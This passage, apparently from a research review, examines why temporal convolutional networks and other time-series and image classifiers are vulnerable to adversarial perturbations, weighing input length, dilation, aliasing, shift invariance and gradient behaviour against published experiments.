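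If the walk is equally likely to end at each of the d inputs, the expected square of each gradient is 1/d. A typical gradient then has size 1/√d, and the absolute gradients add up to about √d. Equal probabilities require the inputs to have matching sets of paths, as they do in fully connected networks and, apart from the edges, in ordinary convolutional ones. Unequal paths can only lower the estimate, because numbers whose squares add up to 1 have their largest sum when they are all equal.

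### Applying the rule to a TCN

A TCN with a last-step read-out uses at most min(T, R) inputs, so the predicted damage is about

ε · √min(T, R).

When a TCN's receptive field R is shorter than the input length T, the "length" in this rule is R, which the designer chooses. Input length and architecture are therefore not fully separate explanations for such a TCN.

For a TCN with k = 3 and two convolutions per level that reads the 140-step heartbeats described earlier, R is 29, 61 and 125 with three, four and five levels, and the square roots are 5.4, 7.8 and 11.2. Each extra level roughly doubles R, so it multiplies the predicted damage by about 1.4. A sixth level raises R to 253, but the input has only 140 steps, which caps the square root at √140 ≈ 11.8. At initialisation, the sixth level would lower the estimate, because many paths now lead to padding zeros, which the attacker can't change.

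These square roots assume that the backward walk is equally likely to end at each step. This is exactly true for k = 2 with one convolution per level and dilations 1, 2 and 4. Each level either adds its dilation to the lag (the number of steps back from the output) or adds nothing, so every lag from 0 to 7 arises in exactly one way, just as each number has one binary form.

For k = 3 it is not true. Each level can add zero, one or two times its dilation, which makes 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 paths for only 15 lags. The walk can reach lag 4, for instance, as 4, as 2 + 2, or as 2 + 1 + 1, where both ones come from the first level. The full count is:

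| Lag | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A lag with c paths has a typical gradient of √(c/27). Seven lags have one path, four have two and four have three, so the sum is

(7 + 4·√2 + 4·√3) / √27 ≈ 3.77.

With equal paths it would be √15 ≈ 3.87, so the failed condition lowers the estimate by less than 3%.

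The standard block has two convolutions, which spreads the paths less evenly across time steps. With k = 3 and three levels, there are 729 paths over 29 lags. The newest and oldest steps have one path each, and the middle step has 59. Even so, the sum is about 4.90, only 9% below √29 ≈ 5.39.

### Shortcuts and averaging

Every TCN block also adds its input to its output, and the theorems don't cover such residual connections. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say that the principles of their analysis extend to residual networks, but they don't prove any results for those networks.

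A rough extension is to let the backward walk take the shortcut half the time at each block. In the three-level example, the newest step, which had 1 of 729 paths, then accounts for 17% of the squared gradients, because the walk can skip all three blocks and land on it. The sum of absolute gradients changes less, falling from 4.90 to about 4.5 if the squares still add up to 1. This calculation doesn't include any overall increase in the gradients, which shortcuts can also cause.

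Averaging is a bigger problem for the argument. A layer that averages *a* values gives each a fixed weight of 1/*a*, much smaller than the 1/√*a* of a random weight. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that if a network shrinks its input to a single value per channel purely by averaging, as a TCN does when it averages its outputs over time, the sum of absolute gradients no longer grows with *d*. At initialisation, the theory therefore predicts that this sum grows with input length when a TCN reads out only the last step, but not when it averages over all steps.

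Training weakens this protection. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 networks of each of three designs on CIFAR-10. The designs shrank the image by averaging, taking maxima or skipping positions. The averaging networks were the most robust, with almost the same clean accuracy as the others. But after training, their gradients were about ten times as large as at initialisation, and they were more vulnerable than the theorem implies, for reasons that are still unknown.

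### What happens in trained image networks

The theorems apply to networks with random weights, so the case for length depends on whether the square-root growth persists after training. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained a separate network at each size, all with the same number of parameters, and attacked each one with PGD at a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range.

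The sum of absolute gradients on test images grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Clean accuracy was the same at every image size. On the training images, the gradients shrank during training and stopped depending on image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to fall back to the gradients they had at initialisation when inputs are far from the training examples.

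PGD training, which trains the network on attacked images, reduced the growth of vulnerability with image size. Stronger versions reduced it further, until vulnerability hardly depended on size. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed until about that point, then began to drop. All four sizes then had the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, as if the networks had first reduced the images to their original size.

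That result makes sense because copied pixels add no information. A network could average each block of copies and then classify the small image. No block average can change by more than ε, so this network would be exactly as robust as one trained on the small images. The same would hold for a heartbeat recorded as 140 values and stretched to 560 by repeating each value four times. The extra vulnerability therefore comes from the solution that ordinary training finds, since a more robust one exists.

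Simon-Gabriel and colleagues dilated all the convolutions by 1, 2, 4 and 8 as the images grew, so that the filters covered the same part of the picture at every size. Because image size and dilation changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, which complicates applying it to TCNs.

Copying pixels is also artificial, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues shrank about 80,000 ImageNet photographs that were originally 256 pixels per side. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way as it had with copied pixels. But PGD training now gave a better trade-off on the large originals than on the shrunken versions, presumably because the extra pixels contained useful detail.

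Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ran a broader test of this kind. They shrank three sets of high-resolution images to between 64 and 400 pixels per side and trained four architectures at each size, with and without defences. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had originally classified correctly.

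Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side multiplies the number of inputs by 39. Under the square-root rule, the necessary change per pixel should fall by a factor of √39, and its square by a factor of 39. For the most robust network at each size, the squared change fell about 6-fold on food photographs and over 20-fold on a task of identifying which AI system generated an image. Both results are in the predicted direction but smaller than predicted. Most of these networks had adversarial training, which also flattened the growth in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

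The undefended networks give some idea of how architecture compares with size. On the food photographs:

| Undefended network | Squared change at 64 pixels (millionths) | At 400 pixels (millionths) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 12.5 | 0.45 | 28-fold |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5 | 1.72 | 8-fold |
| EfficientNet | 11.5 | 0.85 | 14-fold |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 4.0 | 0.61 | 7-fold |

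At either size, the most and least robust architectures differ by a factor of less than 4, while changing the size changes robustness by a factor of 7 to 28. This supports the view that size matters more. But on the image-generator task, the reduction ranges from 8-fold for EfficientNet to about 130-fold for ResNet-50, and at 400 pixels the architectures differ by a factor of 15. So the theorems' result that robustness barely depends on architecture doesn't fully apply to trained networks.

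Other theories also link vulnerability to the number of inputs, but attribute it to the geometry of the data. They assume that each class spreads fairly evenly over the space of possible images, which would put almost every image close to some other class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes instead occupy a tiny volume that shrinks rapidly as resolution rises, so those theorems give no useful bound. The researchers left open whether the effect of input size comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

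*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) provides some evidence that adding uninformative inputs is enough to make a network more vulnerable. It reports that padding small images with grey pixels had this effect. In a second experiment, ResNet-18 classifiers of dogs and churches became more vulnerable as the images grew from 64 to 320 pixels per side, although the estimated number of independent ways in which the images varied hardly changed. Time series are also commonly padded when a classifier needs recordings of different lengths to match.

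### The objection from batch normalisation and weight decay

The networks in the enlarged CIFAR-10 experiment used batch normalisation. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that this distorted the result and that vulnerability has no inherent relationship with the number of inputs. They enlarged the handwritten digits of MNIST from 28 pixels per side to 56 and 84. They then trained a network with two hidden layers, with and without batch normalisation, and with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These are the accuracies under BIM with ε = 0.1:

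| Pixels per side | Neither | Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | not reported | not reported |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Batch normalisation made the network much less robust at every image size, but it doesn't explain the effect of size, because accuracy under attack still fell from 66.7% to 47.6% without it as the images grew. Weight decay removed this trend, even when combined with batch normalisation. Used alone, it lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. Galloway and colleagues found the same effect of weight decay in a linear classifier, which kept 96% to 100% of its original robust accuracy at sizes up to 112 pixels per side.

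This fits the theory better than the dispute suggests. The square-root growth depends on weights of typical size 1/√d, and weight decay pushes them below that. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that regularisation could remove the dependence on input size. Galloway and colleagues refute only the idea that growth with size is unavoidable. Their evidence comes from enlarged images of digits, where the added pixels are redundant and a network loses little by giving each pixel less weight. But a finely sampled recording may contain brief events that a network can detect only by giving a few time steps a lot of weight.

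The ResNet tested on the UCR archive and the heartbeat TCN both use batch normalisation, but the original TCN does not. This difference alone could make two networks with the same receptive field differ in robustness.

### The growth depends on the budget

All the experiments on image size let the attacker change every pixel. When the limit applies to each value separately, the total change grows with the number of values, d, and the square-root growth in damage depends on this. Under a fixed Euclidean budget ε, the first-order damage is ε times the Euclidean norm of the gradient. At initialisation that norm doesn't depend on d, so neither does the damage. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues get √d growth for Euclidean attacks only because they let the budget grow with √d, which keeps the typical change per pixel constant.

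If the attacker can alter only a fixed number of steps, the predicted effect of length reverses, and longer series are safer. With weights of typical size 1/√T, changing ten steps by 0.1 each shifts a linear score by 0.1 when the series has T = 100 steps, but by only 0.05 when T = 400.

Two studies of other kinds of sequence report similar results. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) reports that longer transaction histories were more robust, and that an attacker had to add more false transactions to a long history than to a short one. It suggests that this is because short histories lack long-term patterns. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) compares two attack budgets for transformers that infer a linear rule from a sequence of examples. Longer sequences were more robust when the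 attacker could change a fixed number of tokens, but length had a negligible effect when the attacker could change a fixed proportion. The first-order rule would predict that vulnerability grows with length in the second case, so it doesn't seem to apply unchanged to transformers.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, kept the network fixed and varied the share of the input that the attacker could change. They ran PGD on random subsets of pixels for three image classifiers, including a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Under a maximum-norm budget, the attack's success depended almost entirely on the product of ε and that share, so halving the share had the same effect as halving ε. The first-order rule implies this, because a random half of the input accounts for about half of the sum of absolute gradients.

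The subsets have to be random for this to work. Someone tampering with a live signal usually controls a continuous stretch, and a TCN may depend on some stretches far more than others. In *ECGadv* (2019), an attack on a heart-rhythm classifier, success usually dropped a lot as the attacked window shrank. It dropped more slowly when the target label was atrial fibrillation, possibly because the classifier gives that label to a whole recording if any part of it looks like fibrillation.

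### Evidence from series of different lengths

For time series, the main observation in favour of length comes from Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, who noticed that networks trained on short series were harder to fool. ItalyPowerDemand, a dataset for telling winter electricity demand from summer demand, has the shortest series in the archive they used, at 24 values each. It was the second-hardest dataset to attack with both FGSM and BIM. In the example they show, the attacks needed an ε of at least 0.3, three times the usual value. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues expected this because shorter series give the attacker fewer data points to perturb.

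The square-root rule seems to fit, since the engine-noise series in FordA have 500 steps and those in ItalyPowerDemand have 24. Other things being equal, an attacker should therefore need √(500/24) ≈ 4.6 times as large a budget on ItalyPowerDemand as on FordA. But the ResNet in this study averages over time before it classifies, and for such networks the theory predicts that vulnerability at initialisation doesn't grow with length. The observation can therefore support the theory only if training undoes much of the effect of averaging. The CIFAR-10 results suggest this is possible, but Ismail Fawaz and colleagues didn't measure gradients.

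Other differences between datasets can easily outweigh length. BIM left almost no accuracy on TwoLeadECG, which has 82 steps per series, but barely affected Two_Patterns, which has 128. If length were decisive, the longer series would have been more vulnerable. TwoLeadECG has only 23 training series and two classes of similar-looking heartbeats, while Two_Patterns has 1,000 training series and four classes that its designers made distinct. Any of these differences could affect how far a series lies from the nearest wrong label.

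A proper test would resample one set of recordings to several lengths, then train and attack a network at each length. This would be easy with ECG5000, whose beats are already interpolated to 140 values and could just as easily be interpolated to 70 or 280. None of the time-series studies described so far ran such a test, though researchers working with heart recordings or audio at several sampling rates may have suitable data.

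Resampling would still require a choice about how to set up the network. If the dilations stay fixed, the receptive field covers less time as the sampling becomes finer, so the classifier loses context. Scaling the dilations with the sampling rate keeps the context but repeats the problem in the enlarged-image experiment, where dilation and size changed together. Adding levels changes the depth and the number of parameters. Recording for longer at the same rate is a different test, because the extra steps may contain new evidence about the label. For a TCN with a last-step read-out, extending the recording beyond R makes no difference.

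## The view that convolution and dilation add weaknesses of their own

Under the square-root rule, architecture matters mainly because it determines how many inputs reach the output. A rival explanation is that convolutional networks are fragile because of how they process those inputs. Its supporters point to the frequencies that short filters respond to, the gaps that dilation opens between the values a filter reads, the networks' insensitivity to shifts in time, and gradients that are useful to an attacker. Most of the evidence comes from image networks, and none of the attacks described below targets a TCN.

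### Short filters and high frequencies

A series of T values is a sum of waves. The slowest is a constant, and the fastest changes sign at every step. A filter f weakens or strengthens each wave by its own factor, the filter's frequency response:

H(ω) = Σ f(i) · e^(−jωi), with i running from 0 to k − 1.

Here j is the square root of −1, and the frequency ω runs from 0 for a constant to π for the fastest wave. The absolute value of H(ω) is the gain, the factor by which the wave's height changes.

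A short filter can't separate frequencies sharply because, by the Fourier uncertainty principle, a filter confined to a few steps has to respond to a wide range of frequencies. The kernel (½, ½), which averages two neighbouring values, has a gain of cos(ω/2) at angular frequency ω. It removes a wave that repeats every two steps, but keeps 71% of one that repeats every four steps and 92% of one that repeats every eight. An average over 11 values, by contrast, removes a wave that repeats every 11 steps.

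Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that short filters push networks towards high-frequency features, which attackers can disturb. A large network can fit its training data with many different settings of its weights, and the architecture influences which of them training finds. Gunasekar and colleagues had shown that linear networks with filters as wide as the input favour features made of only a few frequencies, whether high or low. Ortega Caro and colleagues add that shortening the filters shifts this preference towards high frequencies.

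One argument for this view is a theorem about linear networks, but its proof has two weak points. For a single filter, the uncertainty principle sets only a minimum on the energy (the sum of squares) at high frequencies, and a trained filter of any length can exceed that minimum. For several layers, the proof assumes that the whole stack's share of energy at low frequencies is at most the product of the layers' shares. This inequality fails in simple cases. On a series of four values, the kernel (½, ½) has half its energy at frequency zero. The inequality implies that applying the kernel twice leaves at most a quarter there, but the actual share is two thirds. Because of these gaps in the proof, support for the view depends on the experiments.

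Ortega Caro and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10, attacked them with PGD, and measured the frequencies in the perturbations. Perturbations against networks with short filters had more high-frequency energy than those against fully connected networks or convolutional networks with full-width filters. Extra layers strengthened the effect. Among filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide, narrower ones had a larger share of their energy at high frequencies.

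The researchers also trained a locally connected network, which has a separate short filter at each position instead of one filter that slides across the image. Its perturbations had much less high-frequency energy, so the bias seems to require both short filters and shared weights, both of which TCNs have.

Another experiment tested directly which features the networks pick up. The researchers hid a faint pattern in every training and test image, different for each class and confined to low, medium or high frequencies. Without it, the linear networks classified roughly 35% to 42% of images correctly. With it, the versions with three hidden layers scored:

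| Linear network | Low-frequency pattern | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short shared filters | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Full-width shared filters | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Separate short filter at each position | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

Every network found the low-frequency pattern, but only the one with short shared filters made much use of the others.

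This bias also depends on the data. On MNIST, the perturbations had similar frequencies for every architecture, presumably because handwritten digits contain little useful high-frequency detail. A TCN trained on smooth, interpolated heartbeats might therefore show little of the bias, and one trained on engine noise might show more.

If convolution causes the bias, networks without it should be less affected. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate them through attention, with almost no convolution. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained three vision transformers to about 80% accuracy and compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy. The perturbations for the transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet. One layer of a vision transformer resembles a convolution because it applies the same weights to every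 patch. Giving each patch its own weights moved the perturbations to even lower frequencies.

However, the attack fooled every network in the study, including the transformers, on 99.7% to 100% of images. Removing convolution changed which perturbations worked but did not make the networks safe. The test was too severe to detect a modest difference in robustness. PGD ran for 1,000 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255, which Hou and Liu found reduces an ordinary ResNet-18 to zero accuracy. A smaller budget might have revealed a difference between the architectures.

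### What dilation does to a filter's frequency response

The argument about short filters doesn't transfer directly to a TCN, because dilation spreads a short kernel over a long stretch of the series. A kernel with dilation d reads x(s − d·i) instead of x(s − i), so its frequency response is

Σ f(i) · e^(−jωdi) = H(dω).

*Frequency-Adaptive Dilated Convolution for Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in image networks. Dilation inserts zeros between the weights, which compresses the response curve by a factor of d. The compressed curve repeats, so a filter that blocked the highest frequencies may now let them through. The consequences for attacks described below are calculated from this formula, not published measurements.

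Suppose an attacker adds noise that alternates between +ε and −ε. The kernel (½, ½) averages each value with its neighbour, so the noise cancels. At dilation 2, the kernel averages values two steps apart, where the noise has the same sign, and all of it passes. The pattern +ε, +ε, −ε, −ε behaves differently: 71% of it passes at dilation 1, and none at dilation 2. The gains for several waves are:

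| Wave repeats every | Dilation 1 | Dilation 2 | Dilation 4 | All three in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 steps | 0.71 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 steps | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 steps | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The three layers, applied in sequence, compute a plain average of the last eight values. A stack of short, dilated kernels can therefore be as selective as one long filter, although training won't necessarily produce such a stack.

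Dilation can also reduce the noise that passes through a convolution. For example, the kernel (½, −½), which takes half the difference between two values, passes alternating noise in full at dilation 1 but cancels it at dilation 2.

Dilation also leaves the layer's maximum gain unchanged. H(dω) reaches the same peak as H(ω) because dω also covers all frequencies. If an attacker can change each time step by at most ε, the most they can change one output is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, whatever the dilation. These results ignore the edges of the series. Dilation thus changes which perturbations pass through a layer, but not how much the layer amplifies the worst one. Lipschitz bounds, which limit how much a network can amplify a change to its input, also stay the same if they are computed by multiplying the layers' maximum gains.

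A stack of layers can behave differently, because dilation affects whether the layers' effects cancel. For example, an averaging kernel (½, ½) followed by an undilated difference kernel (½, −½) combines into (¼, 0, −¼), and an attacker can change the output by at most ε/2. With a dilation of 2 in the second layer, the combined kernel is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and the maximum doubles to ε. This is because the middle input value in the undilated stack reaches the output along two paths that cancel, whereas each value in the dilated stack has only one path. The dilated stack also covers four input values instead of three, so part of the increase is the growth with receptive field described in the previous section. The comparison uses fixed kernels, but training would probably find different weights for the two designs.

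### Gridding, aliasing and the read-out

The first level of a TCN has dilation 1 and could in principle remove alternating noise before it reaches the dilated levels. But each residual block adds its input to its output, so the noise can bypass the filters unless the block learns to subtract it.

Image segmentation researchers call a related problem gridding. *Smoothed Dilated Convolutions for Improved Dense Prediction* (2018) explains that neighbouring outputs of a dilated layer are computed from entirely separate sets of inputs. The separation persists through a stack of layers if their dilations share a common factor, as 2, 4 and 8 do. The usual TCN sequence avoids this only because its first dilation is 1, and after that first level, odd and even time steps don't mix again until the read-out.

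*Dilated Residual Networks* (2017) reports that residual connections carry gridding patterns to later layers. It eliminates these patterns by adding layers with progressively smaller dilations at the end and removing some of the residual connections. A standard TCN has neither remedy, since it ends with its largest dilation and keeps its residual connections. However, the work in these papers was meant to improve image predictions, and Chen and colleagues tested segmentation and object detection, not resistance to attack.

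More direct evidence exists for aliasing, in which a fast wave looks like a slow one because a system samples it too rarely. In *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) changed image networks to reduce aliasing. They blurred the signal before each reduction in resolution and modified the rectified linear units, which can also create aliasing. They then attacked ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD, with these results for budgets on the 0–255 pixel scale:

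| Network | Clean accuracy | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur at the input only | 90.8% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Reduced aliasing throughout | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Adversarial training | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% |

Reducing aliasing helped a lot against the weakest attack but little at a budget of 8. Aliasing may therefore explain part of these networks' weakness to very small changes, but most of the weakness remains without it. Some of the gain may also have other causes. On the ResNet-50, blurring worked much less well without the modified units, which shift each channel so that at least 60% of its values stay positive. This shift makes the network more nearly linear as well as reducing aliasing.

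*Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) cites the related observation that adversarially robust image networks show less aliasing in the layers that reduce resolution. This is only a correlation, and a TCN has no such layers. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba say that a convolution evaluated at every position causes no aliasing, because it is linear and keeps the sampling rate. By that standard, only a TCN's rectified linear units cause aliasing, not its dilated convolutions.

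That holds when the read-out averages over every step. With a last-step read-out, most intermediate outputs do not affect the label. For dilations 1, 2 and 4, the final output depends only on every second output of the first level and every fourth output of the second. The network gives the same answer as one that halves its sampling rate after each of these levels, so it can still suffer from aliasing.

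If alternating noise gets past the first level through the shortcut, every second value has the same sign, so the later levels receive what looks like a uniform shift of ε. Normalising the incoming series would remove a real uniform shift but not the alternating noise, whose mean is already zero, so an attacker might be able to use the noise to imitate a shift. With an averaging read-out, though, the noise cancels, apart from the effect of the rectified linear units, because neighbouring outputs carry it with opposite signs. A simple test would be to train the same TCN with each read-out and compare its response to alternating noise, but the TCN studies described so far didn't try this.

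### Shift invariance and the margin between classes

Convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so a feature produces the same response wherever it occurs. If the network then averages over all positions, its label hardly depends on when the feature occurred, a property called shift invariance. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) show in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that this property can reduce the margin, the gap between the classes.

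Their simplest result concerns a linear classifier, which gives a series x the score w·x, the weighted sum of its values. Suppose the classifier has to give the same label to every circular shift of a series, in which values pushed off one end reappear at the other. Averaged over all T shifts, each value meets each weight equally often, so the average score is

T · (mean of w) · (mean of x).

If a linear classifier scores all shifts of one class above a threshold and all shifts of the other below it, the average scores must also fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A series' average score over all its shifts depends only on its mean. A shift-invariant linear classifier can therefore separate two classes only by their means, and the best one gives every time step the same weight.

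Suppose two series are zero everywhere except at one shared step, where the first is +1 and the second is −1. A classifier that uses only that step has a margin of 2. If the nonzero value can occur at any step, the classifier has to use the means, 1/T and −1/T, and the Euclidean margin shrinks to 2/√T, which is 0.17 for a series of 140 steps. The attack is even easier if the limit applies to the change at each step, because lowering every value of the first series by just over 1/140, or about 0.007, changes its label.

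Nonlinear networks can behave in the same way. Singla and colleagues analysed infinitely wide two-layer networks trained on one example and its opposite. The fully connected network kept a wide margin between the two, but the convolutional one, which averaged over all positions, separated them by their mean values. Ordinary trained networks behaved similarly on images of a single black or white dot. Fooling the fully connected network took a Euclidean change of about 1 at any image size, while fooling the convolutional network took only about 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels.

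Every z-normalised series has a mean of zero, so the linear theorem implies that no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate classes of such series. A convolutional network that classifies them well must be using nonlinear features, which the theorem's margin result does not cover. For example, one filter, a rectified linear unit and an average are enough to separate the series (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The filter subtracts from each value the one before it, treating the series as a loop, and the rectified linear unit replaces negative results with zero. The average is then 1 for the first series and 0.5 for the second, and circular shifts don't change it. Many UCR datasets are z-normalised, so the linear theorem alone can't explain the attacks on them.

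Singla and colleagues compared fully connected networks with fully shift-invariant convolutional ones on real images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing). The fully connected networks were more robust and had similar clean accuracy. In their most controlled comparison, they kept the filters at the full 28-pixel width of the MNIST images and varied only the circular padding. Without padding, the network is fully connected, and it gave randomly shifted images the same label 18% of the time. With the most padding, it did so 98% of the time. The more shift-invariant versions were less robust.

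Singla and colleagues' comparisons of larger networks are harder to interpret because the networks differ in many ways besides shift invariance. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early image classifier, and vision transformers were less shift-invariant and more robust than later convolutional networks. The transformer result also contrasts with the near-total success of the attack by Ortega Caro and colleagues, perhaps because Singla and colleagues tested a range of attack budgets and used much larger, pre-trained models.

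Shift invariance isn't always harmful, as two synthetic datasets with 2,000 values per example show. In one, each class consisted of random vectors at right angles to one another. In the other, it consisted of sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The average Euclidean change needed to fool each network was:

| Data and network | 50 vectors per class | 100 per class | 200 per class |
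|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

Shifting a random vector produces many new directions, and a shift-invariant network has to keep them all in the same class. Shifting a wave produces only a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, which the class already contains. This suggests that for time series, shift invariance may reduce robustness more when the label depends on a brief event than when it depends on a steady vibration.

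How far the argument applies to a TCN depends on its read-out. According to *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020), image networks aren't fully shift-invariant, usually because they skip positions to reduce resolution, treat the edges differently, or end in fully connected layers. Dilated networks can avoid skipping positions, and averaging over all positions removes the need for a position-dependent final layer. The argument therefore applies to a TCN that averages over time, which is shift-invariant except near the edges, where it reads padding zeros. It also applies to the FCN and ResNet in the UCR attacks, which average too.

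A TCN with a last-step read-out has no such built-in invariance. Delaying a heartbeat by ten steps moves each of its values ten steps closer to the final output, and the filters can treat those positions differently. The network might still learn some invariance if the training data contain the same event at many times. UCR series often share a starting point, so a classifier may not need invariance for them. Singla and colleagues suggest removing invariances that a task doesn't require.

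This argument and the first-order theory seem to conflict about averaging because they describe different stages of training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that averaging stops gradients from growing with input size at initialisation, while Singla and colleagues found that averaging networks can have margins that shrink as input size grows. If two classes differ by one spike in 140 steps, averaging makes the difference very small, and training has to enlarge the weights to recover it. This may be one reason the gradients of averaging networks grew about tenfold during training.

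### Easier gradients and greater vulnerability

When a recurrent network labels a series from its final hidden state, an early value can affect the label only through all the later steps, so its gradient is a product with one factor per step. If each factor is 0.95, the gradient for a value 140 steps back is multiplied by 0.95^140, or about 0.0008. This is the vanishing gradient problem, which makes recurrent networks hard to train.

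Bai and colleagues list stable gradients as an advantage of TCNs, because the gradient passes through the layers instead of through every time step. In the three-level heartbeat TCN, even the oldest value passes through at most six convolutions to reach the final output. Stable gradients help an attacker as well as training, because the attacker also uses backpropagation, but computes gradients for the input instead of the weights.

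In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2024) present an attack designed for recurrent classifiers. They say that gradient attacks perform poorly on these networks because their computation is cyclic and can't be differentiated directly. An attacker can unfold the cycle into a chain with one copy of the network per time step, but they consider this too inefficient for long series. The paper they cite, *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), makes a weaker claim. It explains that unfolding restores the gradient, and that FGSM works on any recurrent network with a differentiable loss and continuous inputs.

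The results of Wang and colleagues also show that gradient attacks can succeed. On recurrent classifiers for ten UCR datasets, the averages were:

| Attack | Uses gradients | Success | Size of change relative to data range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | yes | 72.1% | 37.1% |
| PGD | yes | 76.8% | 22.7% |
| DeepFool | yes | 81.6% | 21.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | yes | 69.9% | 5.2% |
| Boundary Attack | no | 79.0% | 3.0% |
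| HopSkipJump | no | 83.2% | 3.9% |
| TSFool | no | 87.8% | 4.6% |

The attacks differ mainly in the size of the changes they make, partly because they are designed to do different things. FGSM makes the largest change it is allowed even when a smaller one would do, while the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump keep shrinking the change after they succeed. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner also look for small changes, so they are a fairer comparison for the boundary methods. Both needed larger changes than the boundary methods, which fits the idea that the gradients were a poor guide. But Carlini–Wagner's changes were fairly close in size, so the gradients were of some use. The boundary methods were slow, taking about 9 to 12 seconds per series, compared with 0.002 seconds for FGSM.

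If the gradient is small for the early part of a series, the network may ignore that part and so be robust to changes in it. Another possibility is gradient masking, where the gradient is small only near the original series and a larger change could still alter the label. A white-box gradient attack alone can't distinguish these cases, but a perturbation computed on another network can help.

Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, ran such a test on raw audio. Their recurrent classifier used an LSTM to identify a speaker's gender, emotion or identity from six seconds of sound, or 96,000 values. The gradients for the first 60,000 were close to zero. The researchers therefore replaced the LSTM with convolutional layers, trained the new network on the same data, and computed two-step FGSM perturbations on it. They then tested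 the perturbations on both networks:

| Task | Budget | Recurrent network's errors | Convolutional network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.020 | 12% → 31% | 12% → 25% |
| Emotion | 0.015 | 16% → 48% | 15% → 42.5% |
| Speaker (one of four) | 0.032 | 31% → 62% | 29% → 44% |

The recurrent network made more errors than the network the attack was designed for. Its vanishing gradients had made it harder to attack directly but no safer at these budgets. At smaller budgets, however, its error rate didn't change until the budget passed a certain point, then rose quickly.

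This is the best evidence here for separating ease of attack from vulnerability, but it has limits. Both networks begin with eight convolutional and pooling layers of the same design, which turn short frames of sound into features. The perturbations may have acted mainly on those layers rather than on the LSTM. Two steps of FGSM are also a weak attack on the convolutional network, and a stronger one might have reversed the order. The convolutional network was neither causal nor dilated.

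The read-out matters for recurrent networks too. The LSTM that Papernot and colleagues attacked averaged its outputs over all steps before classifying film reviews, so even early words had a short path to the label. Using gradients from the unfolded network, they made it misclassify every review in the training set by changing about nine words in an average review of 71.

Gradient attacks can do more damage to recurrent networks than to convolutional ones. In *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack and Defense*, Galib and Bashyal (2023) attacked networks trained to tell from brain recordings whether a person's eyes were open. FGSM reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 82% to 59% and a GRU's from 81% to 59%, but an ordinary convolutional network's only from 77% to 66%. They tuned the perturbation budget for each model, between 0.1 and 0.3, so these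 figures don't reliably rank the models. FGSM also did more damage than PGD to most of the networks, which suggests that PGD was poorly configured. A fairer test of a TCN against a recurrent network would use the same budget for both and add gradient-free and transferred attacks, because PGD alone could make the recurrent network look safer than it is.

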